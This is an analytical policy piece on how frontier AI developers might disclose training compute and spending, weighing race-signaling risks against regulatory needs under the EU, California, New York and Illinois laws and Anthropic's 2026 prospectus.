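An exact public figure gives rivals, researchers and regulators the same information at the same time. Its main weakness is that the developer chooses what to count and readers can't check the result. Part of the count may also be an estimate. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer that queries another company's closed model often won't know how much compute the answers took.

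Disclosing training compute as a range makes the training recipe harder to infer. If a developer reveals only that training took between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, a reader who knows the parameter count can estimate the number of training tokens only to within a factor of ten.

How much a range hides about a developer's position in the race depends on where its edges fall. The rival in the earlier example has a median estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and is 90 percent confident that the true figure is within a factor of four of that. If the true figure is 2 × 10^27, publishing it exactly would raise the rival's median by the equivalent of ten months of frontier growth. Publishing "between 10^27 and 10^28" would raise it to about 1.45 × 10^27, which is still eight months of growth.

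Rounding to the nearest power of ten would hide much more here. Both 5 × 10^26 and 2 × 10^27 round to 10^27, so the rival's median would rise only to about 7 × 10^26, a shift equivalent to two months. Rounding preserves most of the race signal only when the rival's guess and the true figure round to different powers. A developer should fix its bands before it knows the result, because otherwise it can choose band edges that make it look strong or harmless.

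### A notice that a run crossed a threshold

A threshold notice is a range with no upper edge. To see how little it can reveal, assume again that the rival's estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A 90 percent range extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side, so one standard deviation is ln 4 ÷ 1.645 ≈ 0.84. The distance from the rival's median down to 10^26 is:

ln 5 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations

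The rival therefore already thinks there is a 97 percent chance that the run was above 10^26. The table shows how the rival would respond to notices at three thresholds if frontier training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Notice | Chance the rival gave it beforehand | Rival's median afterwards | Change, in frontier growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | Over 99.9% | 5 × 10^26 | None |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 97% | 5.15 × 10^26 | About a week |
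| Above 10^27 FLOP | 21% | 1.45 × 10^27 | About eight months |

The first two notices are harmless because the thresholds are well below the frontier, but that could change. California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has a state department review its definition of a frontier model every year to keep it applying to models at the frontier. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would spare smaller developers, but rivals would then learn much more from each notice.

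A missing notice can also be revealing. If this rival knew that the developer had to report any run above 10^26 and had reported none, the rival's median estimate would fall to about 8 × 10^25.

From a notice that a training run has crossed the threshold, a regulator can identify which companies must send it safety reports, but it can't tell whether the run was just over the threshold or ten times larger.

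Developers can also try to stay under the threshold by splitting training into separate runs. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses its outputs to train a second model with another 9 × 10^25. Neither run crosses 10^26, though the project used nearly twice that. The California, New York and Illinois laws count the original run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other changes the developer makes to an earlier model, so a developer can't treat post-training as a separate run. But the laws' definitions don't mention teacher models.

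Casper and colleagues would count the teacher model's compute toward the total. Because a developer might openly release a half-trained model and then exclude its compute as a free public resource, they would also count anything the same developer released within a set period before the project began, such as six months. They want a separate threshold for cost as well, because a developer can replace compute-intensive machine-generated data with human-written data, which costs more but takes no compute.

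Splitting a project to stay under the threshold is mostly a temptation for developers near it. A developer planning a project of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have to divide it among at least five models, none of which could be a further-trained version of another.

### Waiting, and pooling figures

If training scale grows fivefold a year, an eighteen-month-old figure is about an eleventh of the current frontier. Rivals have no reason to match it directly, and researchers can still use it to check their estimates and their view of the trend. But a regulator gets it too late to prepare for the model.

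Delaying publication hides less than the growth rate suggests, though. If a rival learns that it underestimated the training scale of last year's model by a factor of four, it may suspect that it made the same mistake about this year's. A delay can also fail because someone leaks the figure early, or because the developer breaks its promise to publish when the figure is embarrassing.

Developers could instead give their figures to an independent body that publishes only the total. The public would learn how fast the industry is growing and roughly how much electricity its training uses. If only two developers contributed, each could subtract its own share to find the other's. With five, a developer that used 10^27 FLOP out of a total of 6 × 10^27 would learn that the other four averaged 1.25 × 10^27, but not which of them was ahead. The total would come close to revealing a developer's figure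 if that developer accounted for most of it, or if the total jumped when that developer joined. One false report would make the total wrong without outsiders noticing.

### The limit set by competition law

Competition law is the main reason to use an independent body. Companies that know each other's planned capacity can hold back supply and keep prices high without an explicit agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union can therefore apply to exchanges of information between competitors. The legal risk is greater for future plans than for past results, and for individual companies' figures than for industry totals.

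Until 2023, when they withdrew it, the US antitrust agencies had a safe harbor for surveys of prices and wages in health care, which companies in other industries also used as a guide. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five firms had to contribute to each published statistic, and none could account for more than a quarter of it. Meeting these conditions no longer guarantees protection, but they are still a sensible starting point for designing a disclosure scheme. Frontier AI developers would struggle to stay under the 25 percent limit, because five equal developers would each account for 20 percent and the leading developers aren't equal.

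Writing about security measures, Belfield suggests that competitors who need to share sensitive information disclose only what is necessary, or pass it through a third party or a government process. The same precautions would make sense for compute. An agreement to slow down training goes further than exchanging data because the companies would jointly limit what they produce, which is a good reason for a government to set or approve the limits.

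### Confidential reports and outside auditors

A confidential report gives the regulator the exact figure, and can do so before training ends. Rivals learn nothing from the report if it stays confidential, and the public learns only that the regulator has the figure.

Anthropic's stock market listing shows how confidentiality can fail. The company submitted its filing confidentially in June 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. On 29 September, four weeks before the public version came out, Reuters reported from the confidential prospectus that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The leak may not have come from the regulator.

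The risk of a leak grows with the number of readers. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes sharing confidential reports between states over an existing platform for financial regulators. Other states would be better informed, but more people would be able to leak the reports.

A regulator also needs a way to catch false figures. The fines in the state laws are small for companies of this size. Once their laws take effect, New York and Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, or about $1 million every half hour.

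An outside auditor can do more to establish that a figure is true. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require large developers to hire one every year from 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to read them on its premises. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

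The Illinois audit covers a developer's safety framework and public reports, but the same arrangement could be used to certify training compute. An auditor who had checked the developer's job records, invoices and power bills could certify that a run used less than 10^27 FLOP. The rival in the example would then lower its median from 5 × 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 and stop worrying about the one-in-five chance of a much larger run. The certificate would be worthless if the developer had hidden a cluster from the auditor, and an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may not search thoroughly.

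Companies differ in how much outside checking they will accept. New York's legislature first passed an audit requirement, but *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that it disappeared during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic accepts evaluators on its premises but refuses to slow down alone.

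### What the law requires in late 2026

Of the four main laws, only the EU AI Act entitles a regulator to know how much compute a developer used to train a model. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of knowing that it will. Annex XI adds training compute and training time to the technical documentation that the developer must keep and give to the EU's AI Office on request. The Commission publishes a list of these models, subject to trade secret protection, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish the compute figure.

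The three state laws use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and put most duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. None of them requires developers to disclose a compute figure. The public report on each new model must cover its release date, languages, intended uses and other basic facts, and large developers must add a summary of their risk assessments. Developers may redact trade secrets.

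| Law | In force | What the regulator learns about compute | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | That a model crossed 10^25 FLOP; the figure itself on request | A list of models |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | That a developer's model is above 10^26 FLOP | Safety frameworks and model reports |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | That a registered developer has passed 10^26 FLOP or intends to | The same, plus a list of registered companies |
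| Illinois SB 315 | From January 1, 2027 | Much the same as in New York | Model reports; from 2028 also frameworks and redacted audits |

New York's list of companies is in effect a public threshold notice, and it could sometimes reveal a company's plans. The amending bill from the New York State Assembly (2026) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has started training a model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on it. Rivals would learn nothing from seeing OpenAI or Anthropic on the list, but if a company known only for small models joined it, they would learn that a much larger run was under way.

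The bill also lets New York's new AI office consider additional reporting requirements without a new law. From January 2027, large developers will have to send the office confidential quarterly summaries of any risk assessments covering their internal use of models. If the office also asks for training compute, the companies will have the figure ready. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises them to keep a memo recording the compute assumptions behind their classification.

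Some summaries of the New York law are out of date. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the New York law applies only above $100 million in compute costs, but the amended text has no such condition.

### What a prospectus gives away

Companies may have to tell investors what they would rather not tell rivals. A company must publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* explains. Anthropic, which had scored zero on the Foundation Model Transparency Index's questions about compute, published its prospectus on 26 October 2026.

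The filing gives the company's total spending on compute. From that and other figures in it, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion went on training, research and internal use. The filing also lists contracts by supplier, with dates. One with SpaceX's AI business will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. If an H100-equivalent rents for $2 to $3 an hour (an assumption), that buys:

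$3.1 billion ÷ (730 hours × $2 to $3) ≈ 1.4 to 2.1 million H100-equivalents

That is roughly what Epoch AI estimated for all of OpenAI at the end of 2025. A rival reading the contract would have to give it somewhat less weight, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

The prospectus doesn't give power in gigawatts or the share of each type of chip, and it leaves the total commitment blank. Outside estimates of the total differ widely. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives a maximum of $567 billion, while Tom's Hardware gives a range of $782 billion to $807 billion. Forlini also reports that, according to the filing, Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers.

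Much of this concerns future capacity, which is more likely to make rivals respond than the FLOP total of an old model. Rivals had already heard of some of the deals, but not all the dates and amounts. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until next year and will face the same disclosure duty if it goes ahead. If a developer withholds old training figures to calm the race while preparing to sell shares, those figures probably matter less to rivals than the ones it will have to disclose.

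### Publishing compute spending every day

One proposal from online debate about AI risk goes much further than any of these laws. It would have every large laboratory publish an audited total of its compute spending, split into training and inference, roughly once a day.

The proposal rests on the strong assumptions that the first laboratory to build AI as generally capable as a person will gain a huge, permanent advantage, and that no laboratory will voluntarily stop just before that point. Under these assumptions, the winner will then spend as much on compute as it can, as fast as it can, while hiding its success. A jump in spending might be the first visible sign, and rivals who saw it could still catch up.

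The case for disclosing spending is mainly practical. Money is easier to define and count than "risk", and listed companies already report their cash flows. A spending total would include chips rented through intermediaries, and auditors could check it with existing tools, without having to understand how a model works inside. Executives who understated it would face severe fines or criminal charges.

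One objection is that spending might not jump. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and records the cost when the capacity becomes available, and Tom's Hardware reports that its compute base didn't fluctuate with demand. If it moved half its chips from customers to a secret project, its total spending would stay the same. Only the breakdown would change, and Anthropic runs all its work on one shared pool of compute. The breakdown could also mislead, because a laboratory that used thousands of copies of a finished model to do AI research would be running inference, and its report might look like that of a company with a popular product.

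False alarms would be common. Daily spending averaged $49 million in the first half of 2026, and the SpaceX capacity will add about $100 million a day when it is fully delivered, so spending would triple without any breakthrough.

The deeper objection is that the proposal works by provoking rivals to catch up. That makes sense if one company's permanent dominance is the worst outcome. But if carelessness in a close race is the greater worry, an alarm that prompts every laboratory to speed up at the most dangerous moment creates the race-signaling hazard by design. Sending the daily figures to a regulator would avoid most of this. Officials could ask what caused a jump before anyone reacted to it, though they would need the power to act if the answer was alarming.

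### One developer, three figures

Suppose a developer near the frontier is deciding whether to publish three figures:

- A model it released a year ago took 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train.
- Its running cluster has 150,000 chips.
- It plans to have 900,000 similar chips at one site in 18 months, and construction hasn't started.

A rough way to compare the race-signaling hazard of each is:

expected speed-up = chance the figure is news × chance a rival acts on it × time the rival gains

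| Figure | Chance it is news | Chance a rival acts | Time gained | Expected speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-old training compute | 30% | 5% | 1 month | Half a day |
| Chips in the running cluster | 20% | 10% | 1 month | Just over half a day |
| Capacity in 18 months | 70% | 30% | 3 months | 19 days |

All nine inputs are guesses, and a developer should replace them with its own. The ranking is more reliable than the numbers, because halving all three inputs for the planned site would still leave 2.4 days, about four times the figure for either of the others.

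The exact training compute of a year-old model is worth publishing, with a note on what the figure includes. Researchers need such figures to check their estimates, and frontier training runs now use about five times as much compute. A range would be safer if the developer has also published the parameter count, since readers could then work out the amount of training data, or if the total is far from what outsiders believe.

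The developer need only disclose a rounded chip count for the running cluster. Rivals can already roughly estimate the count from the site's power and suppliers, and local residents and energy planners have a legitimate interest in it. The developer shouldn't announce which training run the cluster is working on or when that run will finish. Belfield notes that naming the cluster might help cyberattackers, and competitors could time their own releases around the finish date.

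The planned site is the hardest of the three. Construction usually takes about two years, but this developer builds faster, so its site, due in 18 months, isn't yet visible from above. If it were, the chance that the figure is news might be 20 percent rather than 70, and the expected speed-up would fall to about five days. The plan matches the trend, since the record for a single site has doubled every seven months and at that rate would grow about sixfold in 18 months. But rivals don't know that this particular company will keep up.

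By the earlier comparison, publishing the plan would have to make a one-year joint slowdown about 5 percentage points more likely to justify a 19-day speed-up, and one company's press release won't do that. The developer should tell the regulator about the plan in confidence now and publish the site's size once construction is visible. If it has agreed with its rivals to limit new clusters, an auditor should be able to check the plan. If it intends to sell shares within those 18 months, it should assume that investors, and therefore rivals, will see much of the plan anyway.

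### A procedure

1. Write down what the figure counts, and check which laws already require the developer to report or publish it, including securities law. *Evidence: the statutes and the company's own records.*
2. Find out how well rivals can already estimate it. *Evidence for buildings and running clusters; mostly judgment for the training compute of a closed model.*
3. Combine the figure with everything else the developer has published and see whether the parameter count or the amount of data falls out. *Evidence: this is arithmetic.*
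4. Ask which rivals have the money, chips and time to respond, and what they would do. *Judgment. Past cases suggest that close rivals matter most, but none isolates the effect of a published figure.*
5. Name the people who would use the figure and what they would do with it, then pick the least revealing form that still lets them do it. *Judgment.*
6. If the purpose is to reassure a rival or support an agreement, arrange for someone outside to verify the figure. *Partly evidence: unverified reassurance failed in 1909, and the models agree, but nobody has tried this with AI developers.*
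7. Decide the form and date before the result is known, and keep to them when the figure is disappointing. *Judgment.*
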